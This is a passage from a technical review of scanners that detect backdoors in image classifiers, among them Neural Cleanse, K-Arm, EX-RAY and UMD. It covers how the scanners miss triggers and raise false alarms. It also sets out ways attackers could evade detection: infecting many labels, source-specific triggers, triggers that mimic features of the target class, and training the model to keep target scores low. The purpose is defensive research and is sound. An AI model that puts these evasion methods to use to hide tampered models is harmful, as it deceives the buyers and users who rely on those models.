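Liu and colleagues reply that a trigger does not have to be small, because it plays no part in the model's normal operation and nobody knows it exists until the attacker uses it. By then, they argue, being noticed may not matter much, because the model has already produced the output the attacker wanted.

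Their reply is convincing for the situation that scanners address. The buyer of a finished model never sees the poisoned training images, so even a conspicuous trigger stays hidden until the attack, and in an automated system there may be nobody to notice it then either. Visibility constrains attackers more when they can only contribute images to somebody else's training set, since a person may look through the set and spot the squares. It also matters when the attack has to be repeated, because the first conspicuous image could lead an investigator to the trigger.

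The argument from visibility also depends on large-norm triggers being easy to see, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be ways to enlarge a trigger while keeping it less obvious. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of natural reflections, such as those on a window. A reflection changes a photograph's appearance only slightly, but its mask has a large L1 norm. Neural Cleanse can reconstruct such a trigger and still pass the model, because its outlier test measures only the mask's size, so a better search would not help.

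*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists published attacks that use patches as triggers, with sizes from 0.1% to 25% of the image, mostly 10% or less. These are laboratory attacks, so they do not show what size a real attacker would choose. Abad and colleagues also trained more than 11,000 backdoored models and found that trigger size affected an attack's performance more than the share of training images poisoned. An attacker may therefore have reasons to change the trigger's size other than avoiding a scanner.

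### Starting from a triggered image

Rah and Cho propose a test meant to work for triggers of any size. Their method starts with an image that already carries the trigger and looks for a small change that makes the model label it correctly, whereas Neural Cleanse starts with clean images.

Suppose a backdoored model labels a nine as a zero because of a white square in the corner. The image still contains most of the nine, so Rah and Cho expect that a small change will make the model label it a nine again, while a much larger change will be needed to make the model label it a three or a seven. Their method measures the change needed for each label other than zero and calculates the anomaly indices as before. If one label needs an unusually small change, the method reports a backdoor. The size of the trigger matters much less because the method measures how easily the model returns to the correct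 label, not how much the attacker added.

On the same six sizes, the method detected between 94% and 98% of triggered images, including 98% at 8 × 8 pixels and 94% at 16 × 16. Neural Cleanse detected none at these two sizes. The largest square covers about a third of the image, so the method evidently works even when much of the picture is hidden. It would presumably fail if the trigger covered the whole digit, since nothing would remain to move the image back towards its correct label.

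However, the method needs triggered images, which the buyer of a finished model lacks. Rah and Cho suggest applying it to suspicious images that the model has misclassified. A user could collect these while the model is in service, but they would include a triggered image only after an attack had begun. The method would then be closer to a run-time filter than to a model scanner.

Ordinary mistakes could also cause false alarms. When a clean model misclassifies a badly written nine as a four, the image probably lies close to the boundary between the two labels, so a small change may be enough to correct the label. The method treats that as evidence of a backdoor. Rah and Cho measured detection only on images with triggers and did not report how often the method flags ordinary errors. They also tested only one pair of digits, with nine as the original class and zero as the target.

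## Missed triggers, wrong labels and false alarms from the search

Neural Cleanse can also miss a backdoor whose trigger covers only a few pixels. A small trigger guarantees that a small mask exists for the infected label, but the search sometimes returns a larger pattern that forces the same label. The search can also find a small pattern for a label that nobody attacked, and the scanner then raises a false alarm or names the wrong target.

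### How the search gets stuck

The search starts from a random mask and pattern and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. It stops making progress at a local minimum, where no small step lowers the loss further, even if a completely different pattern would have a much lower loss. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a neural network's loss has many local minima, so the search returns some pattern for every label, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Even for the infected label, the result may barely overlap with the attacker's trigger.

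The search can get stuck on the target class's own features. In the CIFAR-10 model with the yellow-rectangle trigger, Liu and colleagues had only a 60% chance of recovering the rectangle and otherwise got a wing. Both patterns work because the network has learned to predict "airplane" from the rectangle in the poisoned images and, separately, from the wings in the real ones. If the random starting pattern happens to contain a faint wing-like shape, strengthening that shape lowers the loss at once. Replacing a half-formed wing with a rectangle would mean going through patterns with a higher loss, and the search moves toward lower loss.

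The size penalty probably doesn't prevent this, because the published program leaves it off by default until the search has found a pattern that works. By then the search has probably settled on the wing, and the penalty shrinks that pattern instead of replacing it with the rectangle, which should need a smaller mask.

One remedy is to repeat the search from different random starts and keep the smallest working mask for each label. If each run on this model had an independent 60% chance of finding the rectangle, five runs would all miss it only about 1% of the time. However, five runs take five times as long, and they are also more likely to find small masks for clean labels, which could lower the cut-off. The 60% figure also comes from a single model, so the chance could be much lower on another.

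*Pick your Poison* connects the problem to universal adversarial perturbations, faint patterns that change a clean model's predictions on most images. According to the paper, attacks that create these patterns optimise the same loss as Neural Cleanse. In a network vulnerable to them, the search can therefore find many working patterns that have nothing to do with the backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 example, the reversed trigger looked like an airplane and made the model predict "airplane", although no attacker had planted it.

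### Small triggers that escape

*Pick your Poison* shows how much this matters for triggers well within the supposed size limit. Its trigger was a picture of an apple that covered less than 1% of the image, or 3 × 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The paper scores a scanner by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

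With 20 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set, the trigger worked 99% of the time. The paper's scanner scored 0.80 on these models. Neural Cleanse scored lower, as it did for every number of poisoned images tested, and often returned a generic pattern that barely resembled the apple trigger. With only five poisoned images, the trigger still worked 69% of the time, but the paper's scanner scored 0.56, hardly better than guessing.

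These attacks poisoned much less data than those in the original evaluation, where Wang and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of the training data. Twenty images are 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set. A network that has seen so few poisoned examples may respond less reliably when the search changes the trigger's shape or colour, which would make the trigger harder to find in small steps. This explanation is only a guess, but the results show that a small trigger can be hard to detect even when its attack success rate is near-perfect.

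The paper's scanner, called calibrated trigger inversion, tries to avoid patterns that would work on any similar network. It first copies the model and retrains the copy on a small set of trusted images in a way that should remove a backdoor. It then searches for a pattern that makes the original model predict the suspected target label while the retrained copy still predicts the correct one. A pattern such as a wing should fool both models and therefore fail this test, while the attacker's trigger should fool only the original. The anomaly score depends on how the two models respond to the pattern, not on the size of the mask.

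This helps only if the repair removes the backdoor from the copy. Otherwise, the trigger works on both models and looks like an ordinary weakness. The paper shows this with an attack that confines the backdoor to a small random subset of the model's parameters. After the repair, at least 75% of triggered inputs still produced the target label, and the scanner scored at most 0.66. An attacker can also use an adversarial pattern as the trigger, which may work on the repaired copy even if the backdoor is gone. Against one such attack on ImageNet, a large photo dataset with 1,000 classes, the scanner scored only 0.55, although that trigger worked less than half the time.

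The type of network also affects detection, but the evidence conflicts. Neural Cleanse missed most of the backdoors that Qiu and colleagues planted in very deep networks. The triggers were small, plain white squares and triangles, and the researchers used the original Neural Cleanse source code, so an elaborate trigger or a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the failures. They also found that the anomaly indices of clean and backdoored models grew closer together as the networks became deeper.

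*Pick your Poison* reports nearly the opposite. Neural Cleanse often failed on the smaller models but detected backdoors in the larger ones, though it often could not reconstruct the exact trigger. Qiu and colleagues changed the network and kept the images the same, while the larger models in *Pick your Poison* had also been trained on much bigger datasets. The dataset alone can make a large difference, so depth by itself is a poor guide to whether a scan will work. For the same 18-layer network with the apple trigger, calibrated inversion scored 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on ImageNet, though the ImageNet figure is based on only a few models.

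### A benchmark by a competitor

Guo, Wang and colleagues, who developed a rival scanner called TABOR, give the most detailed count of Neural Cleanse's errors by type. They trained 20 backdoored models on each of five datasets, using triggers of different shapes, sizes and positions. Each model had one infected label, and the triggers worked on at least 96% of images on average. Unlike most evaluators, they recorded whether the scanner named the correct label.

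| Dataset | Correct label only | Correct label plus clean ones | Wrong label | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Faces (LFW) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 3 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 38 | 16 | 3 | 43 |

Neural Cleanse missed 43 of the 100 backdoors and identified only the wrong label in three more models. The paper's text mentions one wrong-label case, but its results table lists one on traffic signs and two on YouTube Face. Guo, Wang and colleagues also scanned one clean model for each of the five datasets, and Neural Cleanse flagged the traffic-sign and ImageNet models. Five clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

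A wrong label requires two failures in the same scan. The search has to return an ordinary-sized mask for the infected label, perhaps because it got stuck on a feature of the class, and an unusually small mask for a clean label. This may explain why wrong labels were much rarer than misses, which need only the first failure.

When a scanner misses the right trigger, the repair also fails. After Guo, Wang and colleagues retrained the traffic-sign models using the triggers Neural Cleanse had found, the attackers' triggers still worked 75.5% of the time on average. With the triggers TABOR had reconstructed, the average was 1.5%.

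In one test, they kept the reversed triggers that Neural Cleanse had produced and replaced only the rule for judging them. The new rule considers how often each reversed trigger works and how much of it a separate method can prune away. The scanner then named the correct label in 82 of the 100 models instead of 54, and flagged none of the five clean models. So in more than half of the missed cases, the search had returned a reversed trigger good enough to identify the infected label, but the size comparison failed to pick it out.

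There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, the table does not separate the results by trigger size, and Guo, Wang and colleagues attribute the misses on handwritten digits to large triggers, so some of the 43 belong with the size failures already described. Second, they say they used the same network architectures as Wang and colleagues. In the original tests, that group's scanner detected every traffic-sign backdoor with a small trigger and did not flag the clean model. A drop from that to five correct labels in 20 is hard to explain by trigger shape and position alone.

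Their version of the search may explain part of the gap. The formula they give for Neural Cleanse leaves out the size penalty. In a preliminary study that used this formula, the reversed triggers for infected labels were larger than the attackers' originals, whereas Wang and colleagues found them smaller in all six of their models. If the benchmark also ran without the penalty, the mask sizes would contain little information, and a rule based on something else would do much better. The benchmark is useful evidence that all four outcomes occur, but its percentages probably overstate how often a well-configured Neural Cleanse fails.

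### Clean labels in a backdoored model

False alarms also occurred in the original evaluation. Wang and colleagues flagged 23 clean labels in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one in the Trojan Square model. They argued that such labels are more vulnerable than the others.

The 23 flagged labels are easier to force. A low norm means that the search found a small pattern that sends nearly every image to that label, and an attacker who ran the same search could use it. But the anomaly index compares a label only with the others in the same model, and some labels will always be the easiest to force. If the norms were normally distributed, a cut-off of 2 would flag about 29 labels in a model of this size, so the 23 flags do not show that these people's faces were unusually exposed.

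The number of flagged labels also depended on how Wang and colleagues ran the scan. The faster version, which completes the search for only 200 labels, flagged 9 clean labels instead of 23, so a user with less computing time would get a different list of vulnerable people.

The clean version of the same model had no label above the threshold. Poisoning the training data may have made some untargeted labels easier to force, or the two training runs may have produced different spreads of norms. If the first explanation is correct, the extra flags are a side effect of the attack, and it is not quite accurate to call them false alarms.

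### Natural backdoors

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a natural backdoor in a clean, downloaded ImageNet model. A 25 × 25 pixel patch in the top left corner of a photograph made the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, which are small songbirds. The patch would cover about 1.2% of a 224 × 224 image, a common size for ImageNet models. Up close, the patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak.

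They argue that natural backdoors are inevitable because they come from the real differences between classes. If someone pasted a picture of a junco over 80% of any photograph, the model would very likely predict "junco", and nobody would call that a fault. The pasted picture is a very large natural trigger. As two classes become more alike, the area needed to turn one into the other shrinks until it is as small as an attacker's sticker.

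A false alarm of this kind occurred in the second round of the TrojAI programme, which gave teams mixed sets of clean and backdoored models to classify. The models recognised synthetic traffic signs, and two of the signs in clean model 123 were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A search could turn one sign into the other just by producing a pattern similar to the second sign's symbol. Both Neural Cleanse and ABS, the scanner from Liu's earlier study, reported the model as backdoored.

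The octagons and the birds are both pairs of similar classes, and a pattern that turns one class into the other may not work on images of any other class. Neural Cleanse's standard search is somewhat protected against such patterns because it looks for a change that works on images of every class. A scan for source-specific backdoors has to examine each pair of classes separately, so it will find many more of these patterns.

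A scanner that allows for larger triggers also finds more natural triggers in clean models, which cause false alarms. The planted polygon triggers in the second TrojAI round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. ABS sets an explicit limit on the size of the patterns it looks for. When Liu, Shen and colleagues raised this limit to 3,200 pixels to cover all the polygons, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. With a limit of 900 pixels, it flagged 218. Lowering the limit avoids many false alarms, but the scanner then misses some large triggers.

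Having too few clean images made Neural Cleanse miss more backdoors on CIFAR-10, and it can also cause false alarms. In the fourth round, the organisers supplied only 2 to 5 clean images, down from 10 to 20, and ABS had its highest false-alarm rate. The patterns behind these alarms may fail on other images, so they are not natural backdoors in a useful sense.

Reese and colleagues took the best submission from each competing TrojAI team and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The second round had only 2 out of 72, compared with the hundreds of false alarms in *EX-RAY*. Those hundreds came from one scanner with a generous size limit and no filter for natural patterns, while the teams' best submissions had been tuned a good deal. A natural backdoor can therefore exist without causing a false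 alarm.

The two sources also disagree about adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. The organisers introduced it in the third round to suppress natural triggers, and Liu, Shen and colleagues credit it with lowering ABS's false-alarm rate. But Reese and colleagues found that the clean models that detectors often misjudged tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. They did not establish the cause, and they warn that detectors did not often misjudge many other models with the same settings. Adversarial training may remove some natural triggers but also change the network in ways that confuse other kinds of detector.

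### How strong natural triggers are

To see whether natural triggers could match planted ones, Reese and colleagues attacked the traffic-sign models from the programme's eleventh round. For each model, they optimised patches to make it misclassify signs consistently. They tried three patch sizes on the sign and three in the background, and repeated each attack from five random starts. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, similar to the planted polygon triggers.

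Large patches worked on both clean and backdoored models because the network treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign were usually much weaker, but a few on backdoored models worked more than 80% of the time. Many of these reconstructed the attacker's trigger. When the attacker had targeted the original class, 73% of these strong patches forced the same label as the planted trigger.

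After Reese and colleagues removed the patches that had recreated a planted trigger, none of the remaining small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers had been engineered to work almost every time. Black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs were less effective than optimised patches, so just covering part of the sign did not reproduce the effect. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are in practice a different class of attack and that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores.

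This suggests that a scanner could separate planted triggers from natural ones by a small pattern's success rate as well as its size. The bird patch, at 78%, is also just below the 80% threshold. But the eleventh-round models had undergone adversarial training, so ordinary models may have stronger natural triggers. Some planted triggers are also weak, like the apple that worked only 69% of the time, and a scanner that required a high success rate would miss them.

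### Telling natural patterns from planted ones

EX-RAY, an add-on by Liu, Shen and colleagues, takes a trigger that another scanner has reverse-engineered and compares the features it activates with those that distinguish the two classes. Suppose the scanner has found a patch that makes the model classify hummingbirds as juncos. EX-RAY treats the patch as natural if it works by adding the features that distinguish juncos from hummingbirds, and as planted if it works through unrelated features.

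The test uses one of the network's later layers, where each neuron or group of neurons responds to a fairly abstract feature. EX-RAY searches for the smallest set of features that, when exchanged between hummingbird and junco images, makes the network label each bird as the other. The result is a list of values between 0 and 1, one per feature, called *M*₁. EX-RAY then makes the same comparison between clean hummingbird images and hummingbird images with the patch, which gives a second list, *M*₂. It judges the patch natural if

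sum(min(*M*₁, *M*₂)) > β × min(sum(*M*₁), sum(*M*₂))

where the minimum on the left is taken feature by feature and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. In words, the two lists must share a large enough part of the shorter one. If they do not, EX-RAY makes a further check. It uses each list to exchange features in the other comparison, and if the labels still switch, it also counts the patch as natural.

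The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can change the label either by adding strong junco features or by suppressing the hummingbird features that supported the original label. A test that only copied junco features into hummingbird images could miss suppression. Versions of EX-RAY that checked only one direction were less accurate overall on the TrojAI models.

On the second-round models with polygon triggers, EX-RAY reduced ABS's false alarms from 218 to 19 out of 552 clean models, but increased missed backdoors from 22 to 78 out of 276 backdoored models. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 88%, partly because the test set had twice as many clean models as backdoored ones. A user who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm might prefer the original scanner. Liu, Shen and colleagues also report that EX-RAY improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

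An attacker who knows about the method could try to evade it by choosing a trigger that resembles a feature of the target class, such as a junco's beak, and training the network to respond to it more strongly. The trigger would then work through the same features that separate the two classes, so the test would probably classify it as natural.

### Whether flagging a natural backdoor is a mistake

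Liu, Shen and colleagues argue that flagging a model for a natural backdoor, which arises because two classes look alike, is a false alarm. They compare model scanners with antivirus software, where a low false-alarm rate is essential, and say that a developer who honestly trained a bird classifier should not be blamed for the resemblance between juncos and hummingbirds. They say users should reject a model with a planted backdoor, but can keep using one with a natural backdoor if the surrounding system tolerates occasional confusion between the two classes. They suggest that developers publish measures of how similar a model's classes are so that users know what to expect.

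Planted backdoors are also easier for a user to repair than natural ones. A planted trigger is foreign to the normal data, so retraining can train the network to ignore it, while a natural trigger may reflect a real ambiguity that retraining cannot remove. Buying a replacement model would not help much either, since any model that has to separate the same two birds will probably rely on the same features.

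Reese and colleagues give an example that supports the opposite view. An aerial-image classifier may learn that football pitches usually appear next to schools. It may then label a military base with a pitch as a school, and an adversary who notices this could build a pitch to hide a base. The adversary can control the model's output almost as if someone had tampered with it. Reese and colleagues propose measuring such a weakness as the increase in the model's error rate when one attribute of the image changes while the true class stays the same. A large increase would matter to the user whether or not anyone had tampered with the model.

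They prefer the term "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan", because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model. The distinction is sensible because it helps determine when a detection is an error. Flagging the junco patch is a false alarm, and a benchmark should count it as one, if the scanner is presented as a tampering detector, but not if it is presented only as a way to find small patterns that can force an output. Neural Cleanse tests for such patterns, while its users generally want to know whether someone tampered with the model.

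Some backdoors are partly natural and partly planted. One example is the Trojan Attack, which produced two of the models in the original Neural Cleanse evaluation. Guo, Wang and colleagues describe it as finding a natural weakness in a finished model and strengthening it by retraining. A scanner that dismissed every pattern with a natural origin could miss such an attack.

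## Many targets, few classes and chosen sources

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when its search returns a small, accurate copy of the attacker's trigger. The outlier test needs enough labels to estimate the spread of their trigger norms, and most of the labels must be clean. The search also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. An attacker can break these assumptions by choosing more target labels or fewer source classes, and some tasks have too few classes for the test to work.

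### Models with two or three classes

Many classifiers have just two labels, such as "disease" and "no disease". Suppose their norms are *a* and *b*, with *a* the smaller. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both norms lie (*b* − *a*)/2 away from it, and the MAD is also (*b* − *a*)/2. The anomaly index of each label is then

((*b* − *a*)/2) / (1.4826 × (*b* − *a*)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

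In a two-class model, both labels have an anomaly index of 0.67, even if one needs a single pixel and the other needs half the image, because the norms cancel out of the calculation. The scanner can therefore never flag a two-class model.

With three norms *a* < *b* < *c*, the median is *b* and the distances from it are *b* − *a*, 0 and *c* − *b*. The MAD is the middle value of these, which is the smaller of the two gaps. If the lower gap is the smaller one, the lowest label again has an index of 0.67. Otherwise its index is (*b* − *a*) / (1.4826 × (*c* − *b*)), which exceeds 2 only if

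*b* − *a* > 2.97 × (*c* − *b*)

Suppose the infected label has a norm of 15 and the clean labels have norms of 60 and 80. The index is 1.52, so the scanner misses the backdoor. If the clean norms were 60 and 70, the index would be 3.04 and the scanner would detect it. The verdict therefore depends on whether the two clean labels are about equally hard to force. A clean model with norms of 60, 80 and 85 would have an index of 2.70 and cause a false alarm. If the three norms in a clean model were independent draws from one normal distribution, such a false alarm would occur in about 23% of models.

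*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) avoids the problem by judging each label separately. For each clean image, the method finds a very small change that makes the model mislabel it, then applies the same change to other images of that class. The expected transferability is the average share of these other images that the model also mislabels. It is usually low in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the smallest change may be the trigger, which works on nearly every image.

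The threshold is always ½, and the reason is simple. Take two random images from the class. Let *P*(both) be the probability that each image's change also works on the other, and *P*(neither) the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one change works on the other image, and it is equally likely to be either one. The expected transferability is therefore

*P*(both) + ½ × (1 − *P*(both) − *P*(neither)) = ½ + ½ × (*P*(both) − *P*(neither))

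It exceeds ½ exactly when both changes work more often than neither does.

The method found the backdoor and every target label in 239 of 250 two-class models, using 20 clean images per class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis matched the search to the trigger, so these figures depend on the user knowing whether the trigger is a patch or a faint pattern added to the image. The search for added patterns raised no false alarms on 145 clean models, but the search for patches raised 14. A user who ran both would wrongly flag about 10% of clean models.

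The method may also depend on trigger size. The proof that a backdoor gives a high value covers only triggers with a sufficiently small norm. If the trigger is large, the smallest change that causes an image to be misclassified may be an ordinary adversarial perturbation that works on few other images.

With more classes, a detector can usefully compare labels, but a clean class that looks very different from the rest can still stand out. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) proposes suppressing each class's own features while computing the quantity the detector compares. This removes most of what makes a clean class stand out but keeps the trigger's contribution in an infected class.

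### Several infected labels

Planting more backdoors in one model reduces the risk that the outlier test will detect them. Each infected label adds another low norm, which lowers the median and increases the MAD, and both changes lower the cut-off. Wang and colleagues, however, assumed that attackers would avoid planting many backdoors in one model because of the risk of detection.

For a rough calculation, suppose the sample traffic-sign model's clean norms were normally distributed with the same median and spread as before, and every infected label had a norm of 16. The anomaly index of the infected labels would be about 3.5 with one infected label and 2.5 with eight. With twelve, it would fall below 2, even though the backdoors would be just as easy to activate.

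Wang and colleagues tested this by giving each infected label its own trigger with a distinct colour pattern. These are the largest numbers of infected labels at which detection still worked:

| Model | Labels | Infected labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 8 | 19% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 | 37% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 375 | 29% |

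An attacker could exceed these limits in most of the models without an obvious loss of quality. The digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could hold a backdoor for every label without losing accuracy on clean images. On YouTube Face, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the labels were infected, so escaping detection there would make the attack less reliable.

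If every label is infected, there are no clean labels for comparison. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tested this case on CIFAR-10 with SODA, another detector that looks for outliers among the classes. Its score is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. SODA scored 0.14 on models with standard training and 0.21 on models trained to resist adversarial examples. The paper's own method, which does not look for outliers among the classes, scored 1.00 with four of the five kinds of test input.

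In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and in the traffic-sign models all the infected labels had lower norms than the clean ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious user could look at the reversed triggers. That is easy with 43 pictures but tedious with 1,283, and the scanner would have to finish the search for every label instead of stopping most searches early. The user would also have to tell a planted pattern from a natural one, which is harder when the reversed trigger looks nothing like the attacker's, as in the Trojan Attack models.

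A fixed limit on the norm would remove the need for inspection, but someone has to choose it. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis found that the norm separated infected from clean labels fairly well within each set of images, but no single limit worked for every set. For example, norms were generally larger for 96 × 96 images than for 32 × 32 images. To choose a limit, a user needs similar models known to be clean or backdoored. A buyer rarely has these, and a buyer who had a clean model for the same task could use that model instead.

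The user can also skip the detection step and repair every label. When Wang and colleagues did this on a traffic-sign model with all 43 labels infected, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%. Repairing every label requires a full search for each one and a round of retraining, even if the model was clean.

### Several triggers for one label

An attacker can also plant several triggers that force the same label. Wang and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign model with nine white 4 × 4 squares, one in each corner of the image, one at each edge and one in the centre. Each square produced the target label more than 90% of the time.

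A single run of the scanner found only one of the nine triggers. This is expected with a size penalty, because one square is enough to force the label and adding a second would only increase the norm. The label still has a low norm, so the scanner still flags it. However, a user who repairs the model against that one trigger may wrongly assume that the backdoor is gone.

In this test, repeating the scan and repair for three rounds cut the success rate of each of the nine triggers to below 5%. Three rounds may have been enough because the squares had the same shape and colour, so retraining against one also weakened the others. Nine unrelated triggers could take more rounds.

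### Triggers that work only on chosen classes

A source-specific backdoor works only on images from classes that the attacker chose. In a face recogniser, for instance, a pair of glasses might make the model identify one employee as the chief executive but have no effect when anyone else wears them. Qiu and colleagues say that most countermeasures are ineffective against such backdoors.

Neural Cleanse fails on source-specific triggers because its bound on the infected label's norm holds only for triggers that work on every image. Its search has to find a pattern that also works on images from the other classes, and that pattern can be as large as one for a clean label.

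In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on 1,376 traffic-sign models, each with a backdoor that worked on a single source class. They ran the original Neural Cleanse code with the usual threshold of 2, and it flagged the infected label in 89 models (6.5%). It also flagged 3,096 clean labels, or 5.4% of all the clean labels in these models, so an infected label was barely more likely to be flagged than a clean one. The scanner flagged an average of 2.3 labels per model, nearly all of them clean.

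Wang and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed a separate search for each pair of source and target labels. Each search uses only images from the source class, so a working trigger for that class again limits the size of the result. They tested this only on a digit recogniser with one backdoored pair, where both detection and repair succeeded.

The computation needed rises quickly with the number of classes. Ten digits give 90 source-target pairs, 43 traffic signs give 1,806, and the 1,283 people in YouTube Face give about 1.6 million. If each search on the face recogniser still took 14.6 seconds, a full scan would take about nine months on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer method could reduce the extra factor of *N*, the number of labels, to log *N*, but they leave this to future work.

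Testing pairs also makes false alarms more likely. If the norms were normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would flag about 2 of 90 clean pairs and 41 of 1,806. Raising the threshold would prevent these chance false alarms, but not those caused by natural backdoors.

### Choosing which searches to continue

*K-Arm Optimization* reduces computation by devoting most of it to promising labels and label pairs. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to keep playing. Here each machine, or "arm", is a search for a trigger. A model with *N* labels has *N* searches for triggers that work on every class and *N*(*N* − 1) for source-specific triggers.

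The scanner first runs every search for two short rounds, then continues one search at a time. In 70% of rounds it picks the search with the best score, which favors masks that are small and have been shrinking quickly. In the other 30% it picks at random, so a search that started badly can still recover. Recovery matters because the target label had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of sampled backdoored TrojAI models after the first rounds. That share eventually rose to about 90%, and in the remaining models the target label never stood out.

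K-Arm is made more practical by a quick check that discards unlikely searches before they start. Poisoned training images contain ordinary features of their original class but carry the attacker's label, so the model tends to give the target label a raised score even on clean images of the original class. K-Arm therefore keeps a pair of source and target classes only if the target label's score is in the top quarter for at least 90% of the clean source images.

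K-Arm's other addition filters out natural backdoors by running the search in both directions. If two traffic signs look alike, a small patch can make the model mistake either for the other. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, so K-Arm favours pairs where the reverse change is much harder. An attacker could presumably get around this by planting backdoors in both directions.

On models from the second TrojAI round with polygon triggers, mixed with clean models, *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* reports these results:

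| Scanner | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, most searches stopped early | 51% | 3,708 |
| K-Arm | 76% | 1,957 |
| K-Arm with the quick check | 75% | 141 |
| K-Arm with the quick check and both directions | 89% | 341 |

Full pairwise Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model. If the test set, like EX-RAY's, had twice as many clean models as backdoored ones, labeling every model clean would be 67% accurate. Scheduling alone would then be only modestly better than using no scanner, and much of the benefit would come from checking both directions.

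K-Arm flags a model if the smallest mask has a norm below 300 for TrojAI models or 350 for ImageNet models, instead of using the outlier test. It therefore doesn't need a clean majority, but it brings back the problem of choosing a limit. The developers could test different limits on TrojAI models labelled as clean or backdoored. They exclude large triggers and photo filters from the method's scope.

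In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models, training the models to keep the target label's score low on clean images reduced the quick check's detection rate from 100% to 70%. It also reduced the models' accuracy from 80% to 71%, which a buyer might notice.

K-Arm also outperformed Neural Cleanse in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), ranking the correct target label first in 79.6% of cases, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse and 86.7% for the paper's own method. The tests included triggers that warp the image, which partly explains the low figure for Neural Cleanse.

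### Detecting arbitrary combinations

An attacker can use one trigger with several targets, so that it makes the model classify cats as dogs and ships as trucks. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, developed a scanner for any such combination of source and target classes. It searches for a trigger for every pair of source and target, then tests whether each recovered trigger also works for other pairs. If the attacker used the same trigger for cats and ships, the one recovered from cats should also make the model classify ships as trucks. The scanner selects a group of pairs whose triggers work for one another and compares the group's median trigger size with the sizes for all the other pairs.

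The scanner needs this grouping to avoid false alarms. When Xiang, Xiong and Li applied an ordinary MAD test to all the pairs, it flagged every backdoored CIFAR-10 model they tested, but also all ten clean ones. Changing the threshold did not fix the false alarms. With the grouping, the scanner flagged only one of the ten clean models.

In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the trigger was a patch for half of the backdoored models and a large, faint X added to the image for the other half. The table shows the share of models each scanner flagged.

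| Models | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes to one target | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 sources, 2 targets | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 sources, 5 targets | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 sources, 8 targets | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| Every class to a different class | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Clean models | 40% | About 5%, set in advance | 10% |

Neural Cleanse flagged clean models more often than models with several targets. The faint X, which it was not designed to find, probably accounts for part of its low score. K-Arm did well with few targets but got worse as their number grew, even though Xiang, Xiong and Li used labelled models to choose its threshold, which they did not do for UMD.

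UMD also detected 8 of 10 models with only one backdoored pair, although it always looks for a group of at least two. Planting a backdoor for one pair tends to affect other pairs too, which gives the scanner a group to find. In another ten models, each with three triggers for three different targets, an extended version found 28 of the 30 triggers. It still has to search every pair, so it does not solve the problem of heavy computation for models with many classes.

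*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids searching pairs. For each label, its detector searches all possible inputs for the one that gives that label the largest margin over the others. It needs no clean images. It also makes no assumption about which classes the trigger works on, so the number of labels to examine grows only in proportion to *N*. The detector then looks for an outlier among the labels' margins, so it still needs enough clean labels for comparison.

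## Which image scanners assume a small trigger

Neural Cleanse uses trigger size both to guide its search and to decide whether a model has a backdoor. Later scanners often changed only one of these steps, and some also limit the trigger size before searching. As a result, a scanner that ignores size when deciding whether a model has a backdoor can still miss large triggers.

### Penalty, limit and verdict

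A search penalty biases the optimisation towards small patterns. The search can still return a large trigger if nothing smaller forces the label, but if a smaller pattern also works, it may return that instead.

A preset limit is a maximum trigger size chosen before the scan. If the attacker's trigger works only when it covers a larger area, the scanner may never reconstruct it.

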